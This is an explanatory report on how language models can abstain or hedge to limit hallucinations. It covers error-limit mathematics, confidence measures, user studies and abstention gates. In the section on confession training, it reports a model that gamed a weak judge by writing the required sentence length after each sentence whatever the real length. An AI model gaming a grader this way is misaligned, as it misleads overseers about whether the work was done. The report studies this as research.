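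The experiment by Terven and colleagues suggests one reason for the mixed record, which is that a selector's confidence cut-off can fail on new questions even when its ranking of answers carries over. They moved their selector from TriviaQA to Natural Questions without adjusting it. It still ranked answers much better than the original model did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But when it required 65% confidence, only 54% of the answers it let through were right, and its average score was slightly below that of a system that always abstains. Strict grading explains some of the shortfall, because the automatic check rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. A developer could correct the cut-off with a few hundred graded questions from the new subject, whereas a ranking that failed to carry over would need new training.

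### Training a model to confess

Another approach leaves the answer unchanged and trains the model to report on it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to their 2025 paper on the method, describes this work at OpenAI. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

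The method works well when the model has taken a shortcut. In one task, a model had to write sentences of exact lengths for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to write the required number after each sentence, regardless of the sentence's actual length. The same weak judge graded its confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

Confessions fail more often when a model breaks an instruction out of confusion than when it does so on purpose. A model that mistakes a wrong birthday for the right one is confused in this sense, so hallucinations should be among the hardest faults for a model to confess.

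These errors may leave no internal signal. The same model writes the confession and can draw on all the activations behind the answer, so it should be well placed to use any such signal. That explanation fits errors that look like knowledge inside the model, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

The other reading is that a signal exists but the training did not reach it. Barak and colleagues consider it an advantage that their judge needs no answer key. The judge can check a confession about a miscounted sentence against the text. But a judge that doesn't know Marta Oldrey's birthday can't tell whether "I may have the date wrong" deserves a reward, so the model can learn little about such errors from the training.

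The second reading probably explains part of the failure. The selector for Qwen3-14B was trained on graded answers, and it detected errors that the same model's True-or-False judgement had missed. Confession training on factual questions with an answer key would test this reading directly. If confessions then caught as many errors as a probe on the same activations, the lack of grading would explain the earlier failure. If both still missed the same errors, the case that the signal is absent would be much stronger.

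## How much must a model abstain to keep its errors below a set level?

How many questions a model must decline to meet an error limit depends on its knowledge, its discrimination and what the limit counts.

### Perfect discrimination and none

Suppose a model would get a share *a* of the questions right if it answered all of them, and at most a share ε of the answers it gives may be wrong. If its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, it can give every right answer and then add wrong ones until it reaches the limit. When it answers a share *c* of the questions, *c* − *a* of them are wrong, so the limit requires *c* − *a* ≤ ε*c*, or:

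*c* ≤ *a* / (1 − ε)

If a model would get a share *a* of questions right by answering all of them, and at most a share ε of the answers it gives may be wrong, it must decline a share 1 − *a*/(1 − ε) of the questions when *a* is below 1 − ε, and none otherwise. With a 5% limit, a model that would get 57% right, as GPT-5.5 did on AA-Omniscience, must decline 40% of the questions. Of every 100, it answers 60 and gets 3 wrong. A model that would get 90% right must decline only about 5%.

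*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses the same bound as the benchmark for any classifier that may decline an input. The bound is a minimum. A model that could identify all its errors would have no reason to give those last three wrong answers, so it would decline 43%.

At the other extreme, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones has the same error rate, 1 − *a*, on any selection of questions. To meet a 5% limit, it must decline every question if *a* is even slightly below 95%, but it can answer them all once *a* reaches 95%.

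### Errors among answers or among all questions

An error limit needs a stated denominator, which can be either the number of answers given or the total number of questions. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the error rate selective risk in the first case and generalized risk in the second.

The choice hardly matters if the model discriminates perfectly. The limit becomes *c* − *a* ≤ ε, so the model must abstain on at least a share 1 − *a* − ε of all questions. The choice matters a great deal if the model cannot discriminate at all. Its errors then make up *c*(1 − *a*) of all questions, so it can answer a share of up to ε/(1 − *a*) and still meet the limit.

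| Right if it answers everything | Discrimination | Required abstention if 5% of answers may be wrong | Required abstention if wrong answers may reach 5% of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | perfect | 40% | 38% |
| 57% | none | 100% | 88% |
| 90% | perfect | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | none | 100% | 50% |

The model in the last row can meet the looser limit by declining half the questions at random, but one in ten of its remaining answers is still wrong. Traub and colleagues recommend generalized risk for comparing systems across many thresholds, but selective risk for telling a patient how likely an accepted result is to be wrong. A chatbot's user is in the patient's position, so a limit meant to protect users should apply to the error rate among the answers given.

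### Reading the cost from a coverage–error curve

Real models fall between these extremes, and how much they must abstain has to be measured. The usual method is to sort a model's answers from most to least confident and record the error rate at each level of coverage.

The table does this for a hypothetical model given 1,000 questions, split into ten confidence bands of 100. The model would get 570 right if it answered them all. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.82. Each row shows the totals if the model answers that band and all the bands above it.

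| Confidence in the band | Coverage | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Share of answers that are wrong | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 98 | 2 | 2.0% | 83% |
| 93% | 20% | 191 | 9 | 4.5% | 66% |
| 85% | 30% | 276 | 24 | 8.0% | 52% |
| 74% | 40% | 350 | 50 | 12.5% | 39% |
| 60% | 50% | 410 | 90 | 18.0% | 28% |
| 48% | 60% | 458 | 142 | 23.7% | 20% |
| 39% | 70% | 497 | 203 | 29.0% | 13% |
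| 31% | 80% | 528 | 272 | 34.0% | 7% |
| 24% | 90% | 552 | 348 | 38.7% | 3% |
| 18% | 100% | 570 | 430 | 43.0% | 0% |

On a graph of error against coverage, this model's curve starts at 2% and rises fairly steadily to 43%. With perfect discrimination, the curve would stay at zero until 57% coverage and then rise to 43%. With no discrimination, it would be flat at 43%.

To keep errors to 5% of its answers, the model can answer only the questions in the top two bands. It must decline 80% of the questions and loses 66% of its right answers, a share called the utility tax. If the limit is instead 5% of all questions, it can answer the top four bands. It then declines 60% of the questions and loses 39% of its right answers, but one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong.

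A limit on the average error rate is looser than a threshold for each answer. Answers in the 93% band are wrong 7% of the time, but the model can still give them under an average limit because the band above is more accurate. With a 95% threshold for each answer, it would answer only the questions in the first band and decline the other 90%.

A curve measured on one set of questions is also only an estimate for the next set. Nine errors in 200 answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 8%, so a developer who needs a guarantee must use further statistical methods, such as conformal prediction.

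Zhang and colleagues filtered Qwen3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions by semantic entropy. When the model answered 46% of the questions, 3.2% of its answers were wrong. The error rate rose to 8.6% at 60% coverage and 17.6% at 77%. A 5% limit would therefore require this model to decline about half of the questions. The same kind of filter worked much less well for Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects. Even at 15% coverage, about a quarter of the answers were wrong, so a 5% limit would probably leave very few answers.

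### How large is the utility tax?

Yona and colleagues estimated the tax by simulating a model that would get 25% of 25,000 questions wrong. They drew confidence scores for right answers from a beta distribution skewed towards high values (parameters 1.8 and 1.0), and scores for wrong answers from one skewed towards low values (parameters 1.0 and 1.3). The AUROC was 0.71. They then recalibrated the scores so that bad calibration could not explain the result. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. They report a tax of about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and under 5% at 0.95 or more.

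These figures use the looser kind of limit, because the paper's appendix defines the error rate as the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. At the 52% tax, the model answers 36% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about 12% of its answers are still wrong. If the 5% limit applied to the share of given answers that are wrong, the same two distributions would imply a tax of about 97%.

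The result could also depend on the shape of the distributions, which the appendix gives only for the AUROC of 0.71. One way to check is to replace them with two bell curves of equal width, spaced to produce each AUROC. The model still gets 25% wrong if it answers everything.

| AUROC | Tax that Yona and colleagues report | Bell curves, errors at 5% of all questions | Bell curves, errors at 5% of answers |
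|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 52% | 94% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 27% | 46% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | 7% | 11% |

The reported figures are largely accurate for the error limit that Yona and colleagues used. The stricter limit requires considerably more abstention at every AUROC, including 0.85, the highest value they found in the literature.

Less regular distributions can make the share of right answers a model must withhold much larger or smaller without changing the AUROC. Suppose 42% of the right answers stand out as reliable and all the other answers look alike. The AUROC is 0.71, and keeping errors to 5% of the answers given means withholding 54% of the right answers. Now suppose instead that 42% of the wrong answers stand out as unreliable and the rest look alike. The AUROC is again 0.71, but after the model declines the obvious errors, 16% of its remaining answers are wrong and it can't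 tell which, so it can meet the limit only by declining everything.

How much a model must abstain to meet a strict error limit depends mainly on how many errors are among its most confident answers, which AUROC doesn't show. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve instead of a single score, and that they show a new method keeps more right answers at the same error rate.

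They also plot published results from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and find no model that combines very high accuracy with very few errors. This fits their argument, but it is weak evidence of a utility tax, because low accuracy may come from missing knowledge rather than withheld answers.

### What knowledge can fix and what self-knowledge can fix

The utility tax, *T*, fits into the earlier formula. A model that loses a share *T* of its right answers still gives (1 − *T*)*a* of them. At the limit, these make up 1 − ε of its answers, so:

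required abstention = 1 − (1 − *T*) × *a* / (1 − ε)

With perfect discrimination, *T* is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The model with ten confidence bands must decline 80% of the questions to meet the 5% limit, but would have to decline only 40% if it could identify all its errors. Better discrimination could therefore remove at most half of its abstentions. The other half are on questions it would get wrong, and it would need more knowledge to answer them correctly.

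More knowledge also reduces the utility tax, even if discrimination stays the same, because the model has fewer wrong answers to withhold. Suppose the same model learns enough to get 90% right, with its right answers and its wrong answers each spread over the ten bands in the same proportions as before. Its AUROC is still 0.82, but it can now answer questions in the top six bands. Required abstention falls from 80% to 24%, and the utility tax falls from 66% to 20%.

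Real models may not keep the same discrimination as they learn, since the errors that disappear first may be the easiest to recognise. Evidence from Zhang and colleagues suggests that gains in accuracy usually outweigh any such loss. Training for accuracy alone raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points. It also lowered the error rate among the answers given in 81 of 90 comparisons at the same coverage, with an average reduction of 3.6 points over all 90. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, it would cut the abstention required to meet a 5% error limit from about half to about 41%. Some of the improvement came despite a lower AUROC. But when Zhang and colleagues summarised whole curves, 8 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure did not improve, so a large enough loss of discrimination can cancel the gain.

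Better calibration alone doesn't reduce how much a model must abstain, because a correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence leaves the error rate at each level of abstention unchanged. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on images, a standard recalibration method made confidence match accuracy more closely but did little to close the gap to perfect ordering. Combining five separately trained networks closed more of the gap because it changed the order.

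Even perfect self-knowledge can't always separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model has narrowed Marta Oldrey's birthday down to two dates and has no information that favours either. If it picks one, it will be right half the time, and its confidence should be 50% whether or not that date is correct. Under a strict error limit it must abstain, and half the time it will withhold a right answer. Rabanser and Papernot include a similar term for irreducible noise in their account of why classifiers fall short of perfect ordering. For facts like birthdays, the uncertainty is in the model and not in the world, so more knowledge can prevent this loss of right answers, but introspection can't.

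### Questions that nobody can answer

So far, every question has had an answer that a better model might know, but real users also ask questions that have none. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A model can't calculate the dose without the weight, however much medical knowledge it has.

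Let *u* be the share of such questions, and *k* the share of the others that the model would get right. Then *a* is (1 − *u*)*k*, and even with perfect discrimination:

required abstention = 1 − (1 − *u*)*k* / (1 − ε)

If 20% of the questions have no answer and the error limit is 5%, the model must decline 52% of all questions when *k* is 57%, 24% when *k* is 90%, and 16% when *k* is 100%. The last figure is below 20% only because the model can attempt a few of the unanswerable questions and stay within the limit. If it may attempt none of them, it must decline at least 20%, however capable it is.

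Some of these questions become answerable with more information. Of the six kinds that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, a model can answer questions about events after its training if it has newer data or a search engine, and it can answer the question about the dog once the owner supplies a weight. A question that rests on a false premise stays unanswerable as asked. The fixed share therefore depends on what users ask and what help the system has.

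*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could distinguish questions that lack a unique answer from questions that exceed their abilities. Each model had to label the questions it declined as one or the other. Models with high accuracy did not reliably label well. On hard mathematics, a version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning scored 84.8 out of 100 for recognising its own limits. The version with extended reasoning was slightly more accurate but scored zero. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning may encourage a model to assume that a solution exists and, when it fails to find one, to label the question as lacking a unique answer. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's explanations to learn how many of its abstentions a better model would avoid.

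Recent frontier models often answer multiple-choice questions that have no correct option. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on questions about Arctic science, then replaced each correct option with a wrong one. The models should have declined every altered question, but abstention rose by an average of only 5 percentage points, and by at most 11. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined 0.2% of the original questions, so even an 11-point rise would leave it answering about 89% of the altered ones. ChatGPT Astra declined about 74% of the altered questions, but this mostly reflects general caution, since it had also declined 63% of the originals.

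A single error limit can hide a model's failure to abstain on unanswerable questions. If only 3% of questions are unanswerable, a model that gets all the others right can answer every unanswerable one and still meet a 5% limit. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, proposes separate limits for wrong answers and for answers to unanswerable questions, because the two kinds of error need different signals. In five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, measures based on output probabilities predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but predicted whether a question was answerable with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67.

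Probes on the models' activations did much better on the second task, scoring 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87, so much of the probes' success may have come from the wording. On real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which contained a false assumption, the probes scored only 0.69 to 0.73, and the output measures were close to chance.

Telling a model to look for false assumptions doesn't give it the signal it needs to recognise them. When Wagner did this with Llama 3.1 8B, it objected to 74% of the false assumptions but also to 57% of the sound questions. Using a probe to decide when to give the instruction reduced these figures to 42% and 14%. Unanswerable questions therefore increase the utility tax as well as the minimum abstention rate, because a model that can't recognise them must decline some sound questions to avoid answering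 them.

Using both signals can reduce the number of right answers lost to abstention. Wagner allowed the model to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to give at most 50% of its wrong answers. With a separate threshold for each signal, Llama 3.1 8B met both limits and kept 75% of its right answers, compared with 31% with a single confidence threshold. The test contained only 16 right answers, so the model kept 12 instead of 5.

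## Can stated doubt take the place of abstention?

A strict error limit makes a model withhold many right answers along with its wrong ones. A hedged answer, such as "I think it was 2 October, but I'm not sure", gives the user both the information and a warning. The model can still give its right answers, and its wrong ones no longer count as hallucinations. This works only if models hedge the answers that are likely to be wrong and readers heed the warning.

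### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed that the doubt in an answer should match how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if someone asks again. This is faithful uncertainty. They measure it with two numbers between 0 and 1. Confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the original one. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the answer of being true, judging only by its wording. Then:

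faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

For an answer with several statements, they average the gap over the statements.

In the semantic entropy example, five of the ten answers about Marta Oldrey's birthday gave 2 October, three gave 14 March and two gave 9 June. The table scores four possible replies to the same question, with invented values for decisiveness.

| Reply | Confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
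|---|---|---|---|
| "2 October." | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "I think it was 2 October, but I'm not sure." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "9 June." | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| "At a guess, 9 June, but it's probably another date." | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The calculation does not use Oldrey's real birthday, 14 March. Both hedged replies are wrong, but they score 1.0 because they accurately convey the model's confidence in the answer.

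A reader normally sees only one answer and can't know that others would differ. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found mostly reliable answers but a handful of clear inconsistencies.

### Why hedging well may be easier than abstaining well

A model can't remove its errors by abstaining unless it can identify which of its answers are false, and that depends on facts outside the model. To hedge faithfully, it only needs to detect its own confidence and put it into words. Yona and colleagues argue that this is achievable in principle even if models have no internal signal that separates truth from error, because the right hedge depends only on what is inside the model.

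The argument is sound but limited. A program outside the model could supply the hedge without any training, by asking the model the same question ten times and choosing a hedge that fits the answers. Hedging well in a single attempt is harder, because the model must predict how its other attempts would turn out.

A model's confidence is also less definite than the argument assumes. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used three methods to estimate models' confidence in the steps of their reasoning. For the open model QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, average confidence was 0.61 from token probabilities, 0.70 from repeated sampling and 0.82 from a method that also uses the model's activations. Whether a hedge counts as faithful may therefore depend on the measure used.

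### What hedging saves, and what it leaves

Yona and colleagues illustrate the benefit of hedging with answers in which a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence. Abstaining on 100 such answers would avoid 40 errors but also withhold 60 right answers, which the user would get if the model hedged instead.

The user also gets the 40 wrong ones and can't tell which they are. The hedge leaves the decision to the user, who may be better placed to make it because they know how much harm an error would do. By the threshold rule, an answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth acting on only if an error would do less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer would do good. Someone writing a pub quiz might use the date unchecked, whereas someone ordering a gravestone should check it first. Checking a suggested date is also often easier than finding one from scratch.

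The advantage of hedging over abstaining shrinks as the model's confidence falls. An honestly hedged guess at a birthday the model has never seen tells the user almost nothing more than "I don't know" would. Hedging is most useful at moderate confidence, where an answer is too doubtful to state flatly but still worth giving.

Calibration also matters, and faithfulness does not ensure it. If only 40 of the 100 answers were right, wording each one as 60% likely would still be perfectly faithful, but it would mislead the reader. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found only a weak to moderate link between faithfulness and calibration in most of the models they tested, so developers have to check both.

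Faithful hedging cannot flag an error that the model makes every time. If all ten repeats give the same wrong date, 2 October, the model should state it without a hedge, and its faithfulness is 1.0. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge will remove them. These errors are still hallucinations, but abstention triggered by the same confidence would miss them too, so they are no reason to prefer abstention to hedging.

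### How faithful are current models?

The usual summary score averages faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence, because otherwise a model that had high confidence on nearly every question could score well without ever hedging. A model that never hedges gets 0.5.

The 16 models in *MetaFaith* had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten datasets without an instruction to express doubt. They often wrote no hedges at all, even when their answers to the same question varied widely. Simple prompts asking them to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, counting only the best prompt for each dataset.

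Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, tested stronger models with a refined version of the score and a prompt designed to make them reflect on their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. All three have since had successors. Gani and colleagues found that training models to reason did not by itself make them more faithful.

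These scores are less impressive than they look. Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, but that depends on the wording. Suppose a model presents every answer as a 50% guess. The gap between its wording and its confidence is never more than 0.5 and averages 0.25, so it scores 0.75, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its hedges would tell the reader nothing about which answers to doubt. Yona and colleagues themselves reject uniform hedging for that reason, but the score doesn't penalise it enough. (The refined version averages only over the range of confidence that a model actually shows, so a uniform hedge pitched at the middle of that range scores at least 0.75 there too.)

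It is therefore more useful to ask whether a model's wording expresses more doubt when its confidence is lower. In *MetaFaith*, average decisiveness rose significantly with average confidence, across datasets and prompts, in only two of the 16 models.

Training can do much better. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for stating a confidence that matched the agreement among their sampled answers. They gave extra weight to good responses when the model also correctly judged its own faithfulness. A second language model then turned the numbers into suitable hedges. Averaged over ten datasets, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83, although both models were trained on questions from only one dataset. Stated confidence matched the agreement among answers at low levels as well as high, which a uniform hedge could not achieve, and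 accuracy did not fall.

This is the best evidence for the feasibility argument. After training, the Llama model answered 41% of questions correctly, against 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet it was much more faithful. A model evidently doesn't need high accuracy to report its confidence faithfully. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, had used a simpler method, training models on their own answers with hedges added to reflect how much those answers varied. That method averaged 0.66 and 0.67 on the same two models in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

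### Do readers want hedges, and do they heed them?

Many people seem to prefer a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, showed participants pairs of ChatGPT responses about recent events. They explained that one response admitted it might not know and the other gave false information. Participants chose the falsehood 70% of the time, and 68% when they knew they would judge a statement from the response afterwards.

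Another pair of experiments tested something closer to hedging. Participants chose between a plain response and the same response with its true and false statements marked. They preferred the plain one 60% of the time, but only 51% when they had to judge a statement. People may welcome a warning more when they have a use for it. However, the marking crossed out false statements in grey, and some participants found the plain text neater.

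Yona and colleagues respond to the objection about user preference in two ways. They say that their proposal doesn't apply to creative work, and that a model can hedge a single date without cluttering the rest of its answer. These replies don't fully answer the objection, because the ChatGPT responses were about facts. If developers train models on user choices like these, the models will learn to sound sure.

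Abstention isn't popular either. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of right answers, hallucinations and refusals to answer. They were least satisfied with the refusals, even though they recognised that the hallucinations were less accurate than the right answers. Declining some questions also didn't make a system's other answers seem more accurate. A short explanation helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. The experiment did not include hedged answers, so it can't show that people would like those better.

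A more serious problem is that readers may not act on a hedge. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw a label, percentage (85% or 30%) or phrase indicating high or low confidence. They rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a five-point scale, and low-confidence ones at 3.62. That difference is very small for a warning that an answer is probably wrong, although participants were rating a screenshot and had nothing at stake.

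One reason may be that people don't agree on what confidence means. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One user thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer.

Showing a model's doubt can make people rely more on its answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the uncertain words made participants agree with the model more often. Showing a score for each step of the reasoning made them check other sources less. No display reliably improved the accuracy of participants' own answers, though the questions may have been too hard.

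Hedges can greatly reduce people's acceptance of an AI's errors when they are placed only on those errors. In an experiment with human–AI teams, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) hedged only the AI's incorrect contributions. Acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct contributions. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 13 of the 42 fell on correct contributions. Acceptance of the hedged errors then fell by 16 percentage points, and acceptance of correct contributions fell by 18. Neither change was statistically significant, and the samples were small, so the real effects could be large or nil.

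Hedging is therefore also limited by the discrimination gap. The model will attach the same hedge to right and wrong answers, and a reader who heeds it will distrust both. Unlike an abstention, a hedged answer gives the reader something to check, but it can also mislead a careless reader.

### Searching instead of abstaining

If a model has a search engine and its ten answers about Oldrey disagree, it can also look for her obituary. Yona and colleagues argue that search makes a sense of doubt more important, because the model must decide when to look something up and how far to trust what it finds. They cite evidence that current search agents search far more than they need to.

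A rule that required a model to abstain whenever it was unsure of its first answer would stop it from looking the answer up. The rule should apply only if the model is still unsure after using its tools. Doubt also won't prompt every search that is needed, since a model that is wrongly sure Obama was born in Chicago has no reason to check. For questions where errors could do serious harm, a developer may want the model to look up the answer however sure it is.

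### What a minimum standard would require

A standard for stated doubt would first have to specify how to measure a model's confidence, including the number of repeats. If a model's true rate of agreement with itself is 50%, ten repeats will give a measured rate from 30% to 70% about nine times in ten. Even a perfectly worded hedge would score only 0.88 on average at that level of confidence, so the pass mark has to allow for chance.

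Hedges also need stable meanings. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how confident 13 models were when they used each hedge. GPT-5's typical confidence when using a hedge on one dataset predicted its confidence on similar questions to within 0.11 on average, but on other datasets only to within 0.26. Models also used different hedges when their confidence was nearly the same. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that readers interpret hedges differently too. A standard might therefore do better to require numbers or a few defined phrases, and to test them on the people who will read them.

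The standard would then need a test that a model fails if it hedges every answer equally. The test could, for instance, require clearly different wording for answers the model repeats and answers it changes. The standard would also need a separate check of accuracy at each level of stated confidence, because otherwise a model that was consistently wrong could pass.

An abstention floor is much simpler to check than a standard for stated doubt, because an outsider can count the refusals. Such a standard can't set a minimum share of hedged answers, because the right amount of hedging depends on the model. Under the faithfulness measure, a model that gives the same false birthday every time doesn't have to hedge, but it would still have to decline under a floor that covered birthdays. However, a model can meet a floor by declining questions at random, while random hedging would fail a well-designed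 test of faithfulness.

A developer who wanted both would have to count them together. The existing faithfulness scores leave out questions that the model declines, so a model could score close to 1.0 by declining whenever it was unsure and answering the rest without hedging. Users would then lose all the uncertain but useful answers that hedging was meant to save.

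## Can a minimum of abstention be guaranteed whatever the model's capability?

A developer can guarantee a minimum rate of abstention or a maximum rate of errors, even with a poor model, by adding a program that withholds some of the model's answers from the user. The number of correct answers that reach the user still depends on the model.

### A gate outside the model

Hintsanen's claim of a "capability-independent abstention floor" concerns a program of this kind, called a gate. It needs only the model's text, so it also works with closed models. It calculates three numbers between 0 and 1. Self-consistency (*A*) is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. Paraphrase stability (*P*) is the overlap between the model's answers to the original question and to a reworded version. Citation coverage (*C*) is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the text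 supplied with the question. The gate combines them into a "support deficit":

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

The gate withholds the answer if S is above 0.55, so an answer passes only if the three numbers add up to at least 1.35.

Suppose a user supplies Marta Oldrey's obituary and asks for her birthday. All three samples give the same date (A = 1), the reworded question produces a similar answer (P = 0.8), and most of the answer's words are in the obituary (C = 0.9). S is 0.10, so the gate lets the answer through. Without the obituary, the three samples give three different dates (A = 0.33), P is 0.4 and C is 0. S rises to 0.76, so the gate withholds the answer.

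Hintsanen first tested the gate on 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds. Ten came with text that contained the answer. The other 40 called for abstention. Ten of these came with no text or with text that lacked the answer, ten with two sources that contradicted each other, and ten with text that was on the right topic but lacked the answer. For the remaining ten, the prompt demanded a confident answer to a question that the text couldn't settle. The table shows hallucinations as a percentage of all 50 questions. Nearly all the hallucinations were answers to questions that called for abstention.

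| Model | No safeguard | Instruction to abstain | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The instruction accounted for most of the reduction in hallucinations. With the two GPT-4o models, it left none for the gate to catch, and with GPT-3.5-turbo, the gate reduced the remaining hallucinations from three to two. The gate's advantage was that it never withheld an answer to an answerable question, whereas the instruction made each GPT-4o model decline one in ten of them.

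The claim about a floor comes from a second experiment, which used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and supplied no text with them. Without a safeguard, the models answered every question. With the instruction alone, both GPT-4o models abstained on all the questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62%. With the gate alone, all three models abstained on 98–100%.

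### Does the gate provide a floor?

In the second experiment C was always zero, so an answer could pass only if A and P added up to at least 1.35. With three samples, A could only be one third, two thirds or 1. If all three agreed, P had to be at least 0.35. If two agreed, P had to be at least 0.68. If none agreed, the answer couldn't pass.

The formula therefore doesn't guarantee abstention. A model that always repeated itself would have an S of one third and pass the gate every time, with or without evidence. The 98–100% reflects how inconsistent these three models were on these questions. Some of that inconsistency may have been only in the wording, because P measures shared words rather than shared meaning. Hintsanen also notes that if a model always picks its most probable next word, all three samples may be identical, which removes one of the signals.

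Changing the threshold to 0.33 would produce a real floor. S can't fall below one third when there is no supporting text, so the threshold would block every such answer from any model. But it would also block many more answers that do have supporting text, since A, P and C would have to add up to at least 2.01.

The scoring also favoured the gate. Every answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored 100%. Hintsanen says the test measures whether a system enforces abstention, not whether its answers are accurate. The test can't show how many correct answers the gate withheld.

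The first experiment tests other kinds of question better. Of the 40 questions that called for abstention, the gated system declined 28 with GPT-3.5-turbo, 30 with GPT-4o-mini and 31 with GPT-4o, or 70–78%. It did worst on contradictory sources, where seven of the ten answers from each GPT-4o model passed the gate. The model had picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, in words from the text. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these answers (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) add up to 1.39, just enough to pass.

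All three models came from OpenAI and were several generations old by 2026. Newer models may be more consistent, even when they are wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the original answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew, while other errors became much rarer. For four models, semantic entropy detected the other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.36 to 0.54, which is roughly chance or worse.

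A larger model would therefore probably pass Hintsanen's gate more often, because it is right more often and more of its remaining errors are consistent. Comparing answers from different models may help catch these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### A ceiling on errors

The alternative to an abstention floor is a limit on the error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, set one with conformal prediction, a family of methods that use examples with known answers to turn any confidence score into a guarantee.

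The developer first collects *n* questions with known answers, drawn from the same source as the questions that users will ask. The model answers each one, and every answer gets a confidence score. One of the paper's scores is the number of ten extra samples that agree with the answer. The developer then picks the lowest score threshold at which:

(wrong answers at or above the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

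Here α is the largest acceptable share of questions that get a wrong answer. Once the threshold is set, the system withholds every answer that scores below it.

The table applies this to an invented calibration set of 19 questions with a ceiling of 10%.

| Samples that agree | Questions | Wrong | Wrong at this score or above | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% |
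| 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% |
| 7–8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3/20 = 15% |
| 4–6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5/20 = 25% |
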